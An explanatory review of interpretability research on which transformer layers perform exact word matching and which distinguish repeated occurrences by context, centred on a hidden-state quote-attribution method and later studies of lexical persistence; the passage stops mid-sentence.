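# Which layers of a transformer match exact words and which tell similar occurrences apart

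## Layers, hidden states and the two tasks

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which layers perform which computations, and quotation is one of the behaviours they study. In *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024) observed that a model answering a question from a document often copies passages verbatim and joins them with its own "glue text".

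Tracing a copied word back to its place in the document using only the model's internal vectors requires *exact matching*, which means recognising that two words, or two runs of words, are the same string. If the string appears more than once, it also requires *contextual disambiguation*, which means using the surrounding text to determine which occurrence the answer refers to. The two tasks may well depend on different layers, and researchers disagree about which.

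### From tokens to hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Models differ in where they split the text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one learned vector for every entry in its vocabulary. This vector, called the embedding, has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

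Every layer then updates the vector at every position. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a *hidden state*. Layer 0 is the input embedding, before any attention. Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them often use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. For example, layer 8 of 32 and layer 12 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.25.

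The updates are additions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, split the update of position $i$ in layer $l$ into two steps, which look like this if one leaves out normalisation:

$$m_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}\big(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}\big)$$

$$h_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}\big(m_i^{l}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state and $m_i^{l}$ an intermediate result. The attention block, Attn, has several *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position it can attend to, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average linearly transformed hidden states from those positions, and adds the result to the current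 position. The feed-forward block, FFN, processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

The attention term stops at position $i$, so a token's hidden state can contain nothing about the particular words that follow it. Models with this restriction are called decoder-only transformers, and they generate text from left to right. When Phukan and colleagues traced parts of an answer back to the document, accuracy was higher for parts later in the answer, which they attributed to the larger amount of text before them. This is probably an effect of the restriction.

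Because each step only adds, the hidden state at any depth equals the original embedding plus the output of every block so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running sum, the residual stream, as a channel through which layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. The word's identity enters at layer 0 as one term of the sum. The architecture doesn't require later layers to cancel that term, but whether their additions swamp it has to be measured.

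After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

The equations leave out word order. Most current models supply it with rotary position embeddings, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) lists them as the most common scheme for standard attention. The model rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position, so the score for a pair of tokens varies with the distance between them. The rotation applies only to queries and keys. The equations in *Translution* (2025) show that the input embedding receives no position vector, so layer 0 depends on the token alone. Position does affect layer 0 in some older models, including OPT-350m,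 one of the five models that Phukan and colleagues tested.

### Two occurrences of "Paris"

Suppose a document reads, "The Louvre stands in Paris. The seat of Lamar County, Texas, is Paris." A user asks which town is the seat of Lamar County, and the model answers, "It is Paris." If "Paris" is the same single token each time, it occurs three times in the whole text. The task is to link the occurrence in the answer to the right one in the document.

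At layer 0 of a rotary model, all three occurrences of "Paris" have the same hidden state. Exact matching is easy, because the answer's "Paris" perfectly matches both occurrences in the document and no other word. Disambiguation is impossible, because no similarity measure can tell the French candidate from the Texan one when their vectors are identical.

Any later difference has to come from context, through attention. The French "Paris" can attend to "The Louvre stands in". The Texan "Paris" can attend to Lamar County and Texas, but also to the entire first sentence, which comes before it. The answer's "Paris" can attend to the document and the question. If the layers mix information about Lamar County into both the Texan "Paris" and the answer's, those two vectors should end up closer to each other than to the French one. The architecture allows this but doesn't guarantee it, because the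 answer's "Paris" can attend to the Louvre just as well.

Word order matters. If the document had read "Paris, Texas", the hidden state at "Paris" would lack any information about "Texas" at every layer, because "Texas" comes later. The hidden state at "Texas" could combine the two words, so a method that compares *spans* (runs of consecutive tokens) might still find the clue that a comparison of single tokens would miss.

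There is some reason to expect context to build up over several layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, and found it highest in the early layers. For the Texan "Paris", those five tokens include "Texas". The answer's "Paris" comes directly after "It is", and the words that show which Paris is meant are further back, in the question.

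Both tasks differ from *copying*, which means outputting a token that appears in the prompt. The model predicts the answer's "Paris" one position earlier, at "is", before "Paris" has a hidden state of its own. The hidden state at "is" starts out as the embedding of "is" and contains no information about "Paris". Attention must bring that information in from another position, and the rest of the network must turn it into a high logit for "Paris". One known mechanism for this is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. A layer could therefore be excellent for matching but contribute little to copying.

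The output is also poor evidence that the model told the two occurrences apart. Both would yield the same word, so a model that had copied the French "Paris" would still give an answer that looked correct.

### Cosine similarity and the narrow cone

The usual way to compare two hidden states $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

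The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. At layer 0, the answer's "Paris" has a cosine of exactly 1 with each of the other two occurrences.

In deeper layers, hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone of directions, a property known as anisotropy, so even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity. A cosine of 0.95 between the "Paris" in the answer and the one that refers to Paris, Texas, may therefore reflect anisotropy more than any shared word or meaning. It is hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between random pairs of tokens in the same layer.

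In GPT-2, randomly chosen words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, according to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) finds similarly high values in newer models, with averages for random vectors between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers it examined. These values are high partly because a few coordinates can dominate the sum, as *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed by splitting the cosine into the contribution of each dimension.

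The cone can badly distort results that rely on a fixed threshold or compare raw values between layers or models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found background values above 0.90 for several Qwen models and rescaled its similarities against each model's baseline. Ranking two candidates within one layer is safer because the cone raises both scores, though a few dominant coordinates could still distort the order.

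### Reading a layer and intervening on it

"What does layer 10 do?" can be a question about what information can be extracted from its hidden states, what makes two of those states similar, or how the layer affects the output. Papers on matching and copying differ in which of these they measure, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from this difference. Cosine similarity addresses only the second question.

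The standard tool for extraction is the *linear probe*, a linear classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states while the model stays fixed. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained one per layer to recover the input token. Each probe applies a learned linear map and an offset to the hidden state, then scores every token in the vocabulary by how closely its input embedding aligns with the result. In the example, such a probe should return "Paris" for all three occurrences as long as word identity remains linearly readable. Another probe, with the labels "France" and "Texas", would test whether the hidden states also contain the sense. Both probes could succeed at the same layer, even if the cosine between the French and the Texan "Paris" is very high there, because a classifier can use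 a small but consistent difference that barely affects the angle.

High probe accuracy shows only that hidden states correlate with the labels, as Ferrando and colleagues point out. The probe may have learned the task on its own, so some researchers also train it on randomised labels as a control. Even if the hidden states contain the information, the model may not use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right candidate with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance, on trials where the model had output the wrong one.

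Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some middle-layer hidden states in vision transformers that count objects influenced the prediction even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

The *logit lens* is a second way to read hidden states, and it needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers, to get a provisional prediction of the next token. Applied at "is" in the answer, it would show at which layer "Paris" becomes the leading candidate, which is relevant to copying. Applied at "Paris", it would show guesses about the word after "Paris", so it is unsuitable for studying exact matching. It can also fail in some models because their intermediate states do not fit the unembedding matrix. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a refinement, the tuned lens, which first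 passes the hidden state through a learned correction for its layer.

Researchers can test what a part of a model causes by *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising that part, typically by setting its output to zero or to an average, and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Lad and colleagues did this to whole layers. Without its first layer, a model became almost useless, but it kept 72 to 95 per cent of its prediction accuracy when they deleted a single later layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. It is hard to infer from either result which layers do the matching. Every later layer depends on the first one's output, so removing the first layer would ruin quotation whether or not any matching took place there. A middle layer that seems dispensable may still do matching if other layers can compensate for its loss.

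*Activation patching* is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces a chosen vector with the saved one, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the replacement changes only what depends on the landmark.

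In the two-sentence document, the word "Paris" alone does not show which city the model has represented. One could extend the answer to "It is Paris, which lies in" and run it once after a question about the Louvre and once after the question about Lamar County. One could then copy the hidden state of the answer's "Paris" at some layer from the first run into the second. If this changes the continuation from "Texas" to "France", that state contained the distinction and later layers used it.

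Patching a vector from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Backup components complicate both ablation and patching because they can take over when the usual component fails, making it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

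Researchers using these tools have reached three views of where quotation happens. Phukan and colleagues hold that the earliest layers are best at exact matching and that middle and later layers are best at telling repeated passages apart. Rizwan and colleagues find that shared words affect the similarity of hidden states at every depth, though less strongly in deeper layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) locates most of the copying in the second half of the network, based on interventions in the model Qwen3-8B.

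## The case for early exact matching and later disambiguation

The view that early layers match strings while deeper layers tell repeats apart comes from *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*. Phukan and colleagues, then at Adobe Research, posted the paper in May 2024 and published it that August in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They wanted to show users where in a document each part of an answer came from, without training a model for the purpose or running a separate retrieval system. The main evidence for the view is the curves they drew while choosing which layer to read.

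### How the method works

Phukan and colleagues put the document, the question and the answer into one prompt, in that order, and run the model on it once. After that, they only compare hidden states from a single layer $l$, so they can repeat the comparison for every layer to see which works best.

They begin by finding the answer tokens that come from the document. An answer token $a_i$ counts as copied if at least one document token $d_j$ has a similar enough hidden state:

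$$\max_{j}\ \cos\big(h_{a_i}^{l},\,h_{d_j}^{l}\big) > \theta$$

They tune the threshold $\theta$ separately for each layer, which avoids much of the trouble the narrow cone would cause for a fixed cut-off. This step needs almost no disambiguation because a match anywhere in the document is enough. At layer 0 of a rotary model, the step would mark every answer token that occurs in the document, including a "the" that any writer would have used.

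They then look for the source of each copied span. For a span $S$ of $n$ tokens, they average the hidden states:

$$h_S^{l} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} h_i^{l}$$

The document tokens with the highest cosine similarity to this average become anchor tokens. The method then tries windows of neighbouring tokens around each anchor, up to a maximum length, averages the hidden states in each window, and keeps the window whose average is most similar to $h_S^{l}$. When the document consists of separate passages, as in both datasets, each passage gets the score of its best window, and the highest-scoring passage is the predicted source.

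At layer 0 of a rotary model, a window that contains the same tokens as the span, in any order, has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the span. Two passages containing "Lamar County" would therefore score the same.

Human annotators wrote the answers in one dataset, and commercial search engines generated those in the other. None came from the models whose hidden states were compared. The experiments therefore measure what hidden states contain while a model reads an answer that quotes a document, and they cannot show which layers would have produced the quotation.

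### Datasets and scores

QuoteSum, which Tal Schuster and colleagues released in 2023, has 4,009 answers to 1,376 questions, with an average of 3.38 passages per example. Annotators wrote each answer by copying spans from several passages and joining them in their own words, and they labelled each span with its source passage. Phukan and colleagues made the second dataset, Verifiability-Granular, by adding token-level labels to an existing collection of search-engine answers. It averages 69.1 passages per example, so finding the right one is much harder.

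They tested Llama-7b, Llama-70b, Mistral-7b, Yi-6b and OPT-350m. The suffix gives the number of parameters in billions (b) or millions (m). Llama-70b appears in the layer curves but has no test score. The table shows the percentage of spans for which each method picked the right passage.

| Method | QuoteSum | Verifiability-Granular |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.72 | 68.20 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 90.18 | 26.40 |
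| GPT-4, prompted | 90.59 | 62.11 |
| Llama-7b, hidden states | 87.51 | 77.33 |
| Mistral-7b, hidden states | 89.95 | 77.71 |
| Yi-6b, hidden states | 89.24 | 77.61 |
| OPT-350m, hidden states | 75.29 | – |

Hidden states from models with 6 or 7 billion parameters roughly equalled GPT-4 on QuoteSum and beat it by about 15 points on Verifiability-Granular, where four NLP practitioners averaged 92.04. Phukan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's weak result there to the long prompt, since language models retrieve less reliably from long contexts.

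The BM25 row is more informative about layers. BM25 is a search formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. It uses no neural network and ignores context, but it also beat GPT-4 on Verifiability-Granular and got three quarters of QuoteSum right. Most spans in these datasets can evidently be traced by their words alone, so any layer that is good at exact matching has a large advantage.

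Using the hidden states of the three larger models to find copied tokens gave an F1 score of 0.96 on QuoteSum, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of marked tokens that really were copied, and recall, the share of copied tokens that were marked. On Verifiability-Granular, the scores were 0.84 for the hidden states and 0.79 for GPT-4. The 0.84 is much less impressive than it looks because, as Phukan and colleagues concede, the best strategy by this measure was to mark every token as copied. The hidden states' precision was 0.73 and their recall was 0.99.

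### Accuracy by layer

The larger models were all best at finding copied tokens in their early layers and declined afterwards. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), which later rebuilt the method, took layer 5 with a threshold of 0.7 as the original paper's best setting, which is a relative depth of 0.16 in a 32-layer model. OPT-350m instead improved gradually up to its middle layers and then declined just as gradually. Many of the scores were close together, and Phukan and colleagues left the later layers of Yi-6b out of the plot because their much worse scores would have obscured the other differences.

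The best thresholds also varied with depth, and in Llama-7b they were higher for the early layers. Phukan and colleagues suspect that these layers need a stricter filter because low-level information is more likely to overlap by chance. Another possible reason is that two occurrences of a token start with a cosine similarity of 1, which falls as the layers add context. A strict threshold would then work well in early layers but reject genuine copies in later ones.

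In attribution, the task of finding the right passage, the larger models were most accurate at layer 0. Accuracy then dipped before rising slightly in the middle and later layers. Phukan and colleagues explain the high accuracy at layer 0 by noting that many spans occur in only one passage, so a string match is enough to find it. They excluded layer 0 when choosing the best layer for each larger model, reasoning that it favours exact matches. The table's scores for those models therefore come from layer 1 or deeper, even though layer 0 did best on the training data.

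They interpreted the late upturn as a trade-off in which context makes the match less exact but helps with strings that occur more than once. A slight upturn on mixed data would be weak evidence for that, so in an appendix they isolated the hard cases, which are the QuoteSum test examples where the correct substring occurs in several passages. They compared every layer on these examples with a baseline that picks one of the occurrences at random.

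On this subset, the layers ranked differently. Early layers did worse than the random baseline, and accuracy rose with depth, peaking in the middle layers for Llama-70b and Mistral-7b and in later layers for Llama-7b and OPT-350m.

This reversal is the strongest part of the case. The models and the cosine measure stayed the same, and the examples came from the same dataset, so the main change was that exact matching no longer sufficed. If hidden states just got worse for this purpose with depth, the deeper layers should have done worse than the early ones on the repeated strings too. Anisotropy is also an unlikely explanation, because candidates are compared only within one layer. The deeper layers must contain some information about context that the early layers lack, in a form that affects the cosine. The depth required is less clear, since the best region differed even between the two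 sizes of Llama.

### Why OPT-350m behaves differently

OPT-350m adds a learned position vector to each token embedding before the first layer. If $E[t]$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $P[i]$ the vector for position $i$, then

$$h_i^{0} = E[t_i] + P[i]$$

Two occurrences of "Paris" therefore start with different hidden states, with a cosine similarity below 1. A different word near one occurrence might even be closer to it than the other "Paris" is, if neighbouring position vectors resemble each other. Phukan and colleagues say this is why OPT-350m starts low on attribution and improves towards its middle and final layers, while the larger models, which all use rotary positions, start at their peak.

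For copied tokens, they explain OPT's peak in the middle layers differently. They cite 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues, according to which early layers often handle low-level features and late layers concentrate on predicting the next token. The explanations are hard to choose between because OPT-350m is also about 17 times smaller than the next smallest model in the comparison. Testing a larger model with learned positions would help separate the effects of size and position encoding. On repeated strings, both OPT-350m and Llama-7b did best in later layers, so that half of the claim doesn't seem to depend on rotary positions.

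### Why early layers could do worse than chance

Phukan and colleagues say that early layers capture basic features of the text and are unsuited to a task as complex as disambiguation. This explains why those layers would do no better than chance, but not why they score below the random baseline. A method that chose among the occurrences at random should score about the same as the baseline, so something else must lower the early layers' scores. The paper does not establish what, and the explanations that follow are inferences.

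The comparison may be uneven, because the random baseline chooses only among passages that contain the string, whereas the method has to find those passages first. Suppose two passages contain the string, and a layer picks one of them 90 per cent of the time but chooses between them at random. It would score 45 per cent against a baseline of 50. Counting how often each layer picks a passage without the string would show how much this matters.

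Ties could also affect the result at layer 0 of a rotary model. If the program always returns the first of the passages with equal scores, the result depends on where the annotators tended to find their quotations, and could be above or below chance.

In the layers just above, context could favour the wrong passage. Lad and colleagues found that early layers in other models attend disproportionately to the few preceding tokens. In QuoteSum, those tokens may be glue text or come from another passage. In one example from the prompts that Phukan and colleagues gave the GPT models, the question is who the Bond girl was in *You Only Live Twice*. The answer takes "Aki" and "Bond" from one passage and the film's title from another, and the words directly before the title are "Bond girl in". If an early layer adds mostly information from those words to the title's hidden states, it would favour whichever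 passage has similar words before the title, which may not be the passage the annotators marked. A layer with access to more of the question and answer would have more information for telling the passages apart.

### What the repeated strings can and cannot test

The Bond example also shows that the correct answer can be debatable. The film's title appears in at least three of the five passages, and the annotators assigned even the word "the" to a single passage. Some spans may have no true source, so their labels reflect only the annotator's habit. This makes perfect accuracy unattainable for any layer, but it should not obviously favour one depth over another.

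Scoring by passage is a more serious restriction. The subset contains strings that recur across different passages, and a prediction is correct if it identifies the right passage. If both sentences about Paris were in the same passage, choosing the wrong "Paris" would still count as correct. A hidden state could also succeed by representing the passage's general topic rather than anything specific to that occurrence of the word. The result therefore supports the claim that hidden states distinguish passages, which is weaker than the claim that they distinguish positions.

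All the labelled spans are verbatim. To test whether the method could handle other wording, Phukan and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the copied spans in QuoteSum while leaving names and other entities intact. Mistral-7b's score fell from 89.95 to 87.06 per cent and OPT-350m's from 75.29 to 71.18. BM25 lost less than two points, so the entities alone must have been enough to identify most passages, and Phukan and colleagues judged the test too easy to offer much insight. They also traced a Spanish span to its English source, where string matching would be of little use, but this was a single demonstration.

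Finally, the disambiguation curve comes from one dataset with few passages per question, and most repeated strings probably leave only two or three candidates. Phukan and colleagues plotted the curves without publishing the underlying values, so it is hard to tell how far below chance the early layers fell or how much better the middle layers did.

### Attempts to reuse the method

No later study seems to have measured the disambiguation curve on newer models. Several groups have reimplemented the method as a baseline for their own attribution systems, but their papers compare methods and do not show how the layers differ.

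In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024) used the middle layer because Phukan and colleagues had reported that middle layers work well across models. With Llama2 7B Chat they got 77.1 per cent on QuoteSum and 64.5 on Verifiability-Granular, compared with the 87.5 and 77.3 that Phukan and colleagues reported for Llama-7b. Qwen2 7B did slightly better, at 80.4 and 67.1. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured 80.73 per cent on QuoteSum for a Mistral 7B model and 75.59 for Yi-6B, roughly 9 and 14 points below the original scores.

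These gaps may come from differences in model version, window length or layer, and Hirsch and colleagues note that no source code was available to check against. The gaps cast doubt on the absolute scores but give little evidence about the order of the layers, which nobody has re-measured.

Xiao and colleagues also used the method to look up values in a long list of random key–value pairs. A plain string search solves this task perfectly, but searching with hidden states reached 90.98 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 73.35 per cent for Mistral. Mixing context into hidden states can apparently make matching less exact, although averaging over the tokens of a random string might also explain the errors.

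Unlike Ding and colleagues, Hirsch and colleagues used an early layer, layer 5, to locate the exact words that support a single fact. This layer was the best setting for finding copied tokens. In summaries of several documents, the text selected using layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B supported the fact in only 18.0 per cent of cases, compared with 62.5 per cent when GPT-4o was prompted to do the task. The layer 5 figure rose to 28.6 per cent for summaries from a system that had already narrowed the sources down to short spans. We would expect a poor result over whole documents if early layers match words but cannot tell places apart. However, Hirsch and colleagues tried no deeper layer, and many of their facts were not verbatim quotations, so the low score could have other causes.

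Ding and colleagues provide better evidence that the middle layer finds something relevant. They deleted the passage the method chose and measured how much the log probability of the span fell under the model that generated it. When Qwen2 generated the answers on QuoteSum and its own middle layer chose the passages, the average drop was 5.85, compared with 0.81 for deleting a random passage and 6.41 for deleting the best possible one. The chosen passages mattered to the output, but without the same test on an early layer, this result doesn't show that the layer's depth was responsible.

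### Middle layers in vision-language models

The direct follow-up, *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025), moved from documents to images. It looked for wrong answers in vision-language models, which convert an image into a grid of patches and process each patch as if it were a token. For example, a model might be asked for the colour of a person's hair and answer "green" when only the person's jacket is green. The logit lens can detect that some patch suggests "green", but not what the colour belongs to. A similar problem arises when "Paris" appears twice in a document and only the string can be used to choose between the two occurrences.

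Their method, ContextualLens, averages the hidden states of the answer tokens at one intermediate layer and compares the result with the hidden state of every image patch, also at an intermediate layer. A low maximum similarity suggests that nothing in the image supports the answer. They evaluated it with mean average precision, which is higher when a score better separates right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen2-VL-7B, ContextualLens scored 0.911 on attributes such as colour, against 0.830 for the logit lens, and 0.685 on comparisons between objects, against 0.558. Random scores gave 0.812 and 0.548, so the logit lens did little better than chance on either task. For counting, the model's own output probabilities worked better than ContextualLens, at 0.956 against 0.889, probably because a patch showing a car has little in common with the word "two".

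Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as the reason to expect contextual information in middle layers. Their results are consistent with this, but they compare ContextualLens with the logit lens, not with the same cosine method in early layers. In the other model they tested, a version of InternLM, the layers that did consistently well across categories were layer 13 for the image and layer 27 for the text. Layer 27 is late in a 32-layer network. An image patch has no string to match, so the experiment can't show whether exact matching is best done early.

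### Indirect evidence from newer models

Some recent studies with other aims also suggest that exact matching happens early. In *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), a probe that identified the source named in a search query worked better on the first layers than on the middle ones. The paper attributes this to the name appearing in the query itself, so identifying it requires no deeper understanding.

*AttentionRetriever* (2026) deals with the contextual half of the claim. It uses attention in Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen-2.5 3B and a Mistral model to rank the paragraphs of a long document for questions with several linked subqueries, such as where the director of a certain film was born, which requires finding the director first. In later layers, the models tended to focus on subqueries that depended on an earlier answer, presumably after collecting the information they needed. The task does not involve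 choosing between identical strings, but the result fits the idea that context takes several layers to build up.

Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, recorded the brain activity (EEG) of one participant reading about 250,000 words, shown one at a time. For every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a decoder to predict a word's hidden state from half a second of EEG, then checked whether the right word was among the ten candidates closest to the prediction.

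One test isolated word identity by drawing all the candidates from the same passage, so that knowing the topic would not help. The decoder's advantage over chance was 10.1 percentage points at layer 0, peaked at 11.8 at layer 1 and then declined steadily. A second test isolated context by mixing candidates from many passages and replacing each prediction with the prediction for another word from the same stretch of reading. Any remaining advantage had to come from what the words of a passage have in common. This advantage grew with depth, from 1.0 to 7.2 points.

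That shared information is the kind that would help choose between passages in QuoteSum, and Llama-3.1-8B is newer than the models in the 2024 curves. But the study had only one participant and did not test repeated strings, so it is far from a replication. It also found that information about the individual word lasted to the end of the network. At layer 32, the decoder still had an advantage of 7.6 points among words from the same passage.

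## The case that word identity persists through the network

In the EEG study, information about individual words lasted to the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This is hard to reconcile with a strict division in which early layers handle strings and late layers handle context. Rizwan and colleagues go further and argue that representations do not shift cleanly from wording to meaning in deeper layers. In the models they measured, texts that share words tend to have similar hidden states at every depth, even when their meanings differ.

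### Identity and the training objective

Earlier work mostly found that identity fades, at a rate that depends on what the model has to predict. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same six-layer architecture on the same English text for three different jobs. One model translated, one predicted the next word from left to right, and one filled in masked words, as BERT does. They then estimated the mutual information between an input token $T$ and its hidden state at each layer. A direct estimate is impractical for vectors of 512 numbers, so they sorted the hidden states of 5 million token occurrences into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster $C$ in place of the vector:

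$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

The value is zero if the cluster gives no clue to the token, and it rises as the cluster narrows down the possibilities.

In the next-word model, this quantity fell steadily from bottom to top. It fell much less in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues explain the differences by what each model has to output. A masked-word model has to predict the token at the current position, so it needs that token's identity at the end, while a next-word model has to predict the following token and can discard much of the information about the current one.

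They also ran a check closer to exact matching. For a word such as "is", they mixed 1,000 of its hidden states with 9,000 hidden states of words with similar embeddings, such as "are" and "was", and counted how many of the nearest neighbours of each "is" were also "is". The curves had almost the same shapes as before. If larger models behaved like this small next-word model, string matching would get worse layer by layer, much as the first view suggests.

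In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how often a BERT hidden state can be traced back to its input token. They trained a map from hidden states to input embeddings, then checked whether the nearest embedding in the same text belonged to the right token. Tokens largely kept their identity, though less so in later layers. The identity information lay mostly in the direction of the vector, which is what cosine similarity compares. They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to a hidden state. The token at the same position contributed less with depth, but typically still more than any other single token.

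This was a fairly lenient test. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so the map had to pick from about 58 candidates rather than from BERT's whole vocabulary. BERT also adds a position vector to each input embedding, as OPT-350m does, so the map could have succeeded partly by recovering the position instead of the word.

### Paraphrases and lookalikes

Rizwan and colleagues compare whole sentences in triplets. Each triplet has an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ that keeps the meaning, and a distractor $q$ that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. For example, one anchor says that a motorcycle is parked inside of a building. Its paraphrase says that the building contains the parked motorcycle, and its distractor is the anchor with "inside" changed to "outside".

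For every layer $\ell$, they turn each sentence into one vector, either by averaging the hidden states of its tokens or by taking the hidden state of the last token. They scale the vectors to length 1 and measure the distance $\delta_\ell$ between them, which ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity would. The layer succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

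$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,q)\in D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\delta_\ell(a,p) < \min\{\delta_\ell(a,q),\ \delta_\ell(p,q)\}\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of triplets, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third.

The triplets came from two sources. CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts, supplied 125,000, in which the distractor is usually a prompt for the same fact about someone else. SugarCrepe++ supplied 4,752 image captions with changes to objects, attributes or relations. The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after instruction tuning, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model that adapts Gemma 3. Embedding models are trained further so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

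In Llama and Gemma, shared words caused errors throughout the network. These errors became less common in the later layers, which were the only ones to separate paraphrases from distractors with some reliability. Even there, failures on SugarCrepe++ remained frequent. The base and instruction-tuned versions performed similarly up to about half depth. After that the tuned versions improved faster, so instruction tuning seems to have changed mainly the upper half. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact but struggled with captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed.

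Some of the early failures are unavoidable because the two captions have the same average. In one triplet, the anchor describes a child holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake, and the distractor swaps the two verbs. Both captions contain the same words, so their averages are identical at layer 0 of a rotary model, and no paraphrase can be closer to the anchor than the distractor is. Failures in the upper layers are better evidence that word identity persists, because by then many rounds of attention could have separated the two captions.

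A low success rate may mean that the hidden states represent wording too strongly or that they represent meaning too weakly, and the triplets alone cannot show which.

Two further experiments tested for practical effects. BERTScore is a metric that matches each token of one text to the most similar token of another by cosine similarity, much like the first step of Phukan and colleagues' method. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that reused a document's words but were about something else. In 64 per cent of 500 cases, BERTScore rated such a text at least as highly as the genuine summary. The metric used token vectors from layer 40 of DeBERTa-XLarge, so token matching in a deep layer can evidently still depend on the words themselves. However, DeBERTa is not a left-to-right model, and the 2019 results give some reason to expect the two kinds of model to differ near the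 top layer.

The other experiment changed 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B by editing its weights and then tested prompts about unrelated facts. The model's top prediction changed for 56.6 per cent of prompts worded like an edited one, and for 49.3 per cent of prompts that asked about the same unrelated facts in different words. Shared wording therefore affects the model's output as well as the geometry of its vectors. But most of the changes must have had another cause, since the prediction also changed for nearly half of the differently worded prompts.

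### The dip around the middle

Rizwan and colleagues trained their token-identity probes on 50-token passages from Wikipedia to measure wording separately from meaning. Each probe's linear map initially leaves the hidden state unchanged, and training mildly penalises departures from that starting point. Each layer has its own probe, so the probes should still work well if the vectors are only rotated from one layer to the next.

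Token identity was easiest to read in the earliest layers and became harder to read with depth, reaching a low point around the middle of the network. It then partly recovered before declining again near the end. The recovery is hard to reconcile with the steady decline in the 2019 next-word model. The decline near the end fits the older explanation better, because the final layers have to prepare the next token.

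Every layer was tested for how well it captures meaning on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a set of tasks such as classification and retrieval. Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, fell in the middle layers and recovered near the top. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the middle layers gave up wording in exchange for meaning. Reranking stayed flat, and clustering generally improved with depth. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last.

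Together, these results show that hidden states at about 40 to 60 per cent of depth represent both wording and meaning poorly. Triplet failures were also most frequent there. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which context simply replaces wording as depth increases.

Rizwan and colleagues link the dip to compression. They measure how many directions the token vectors of a prompt occupy, using an entropy that in its simplest form is

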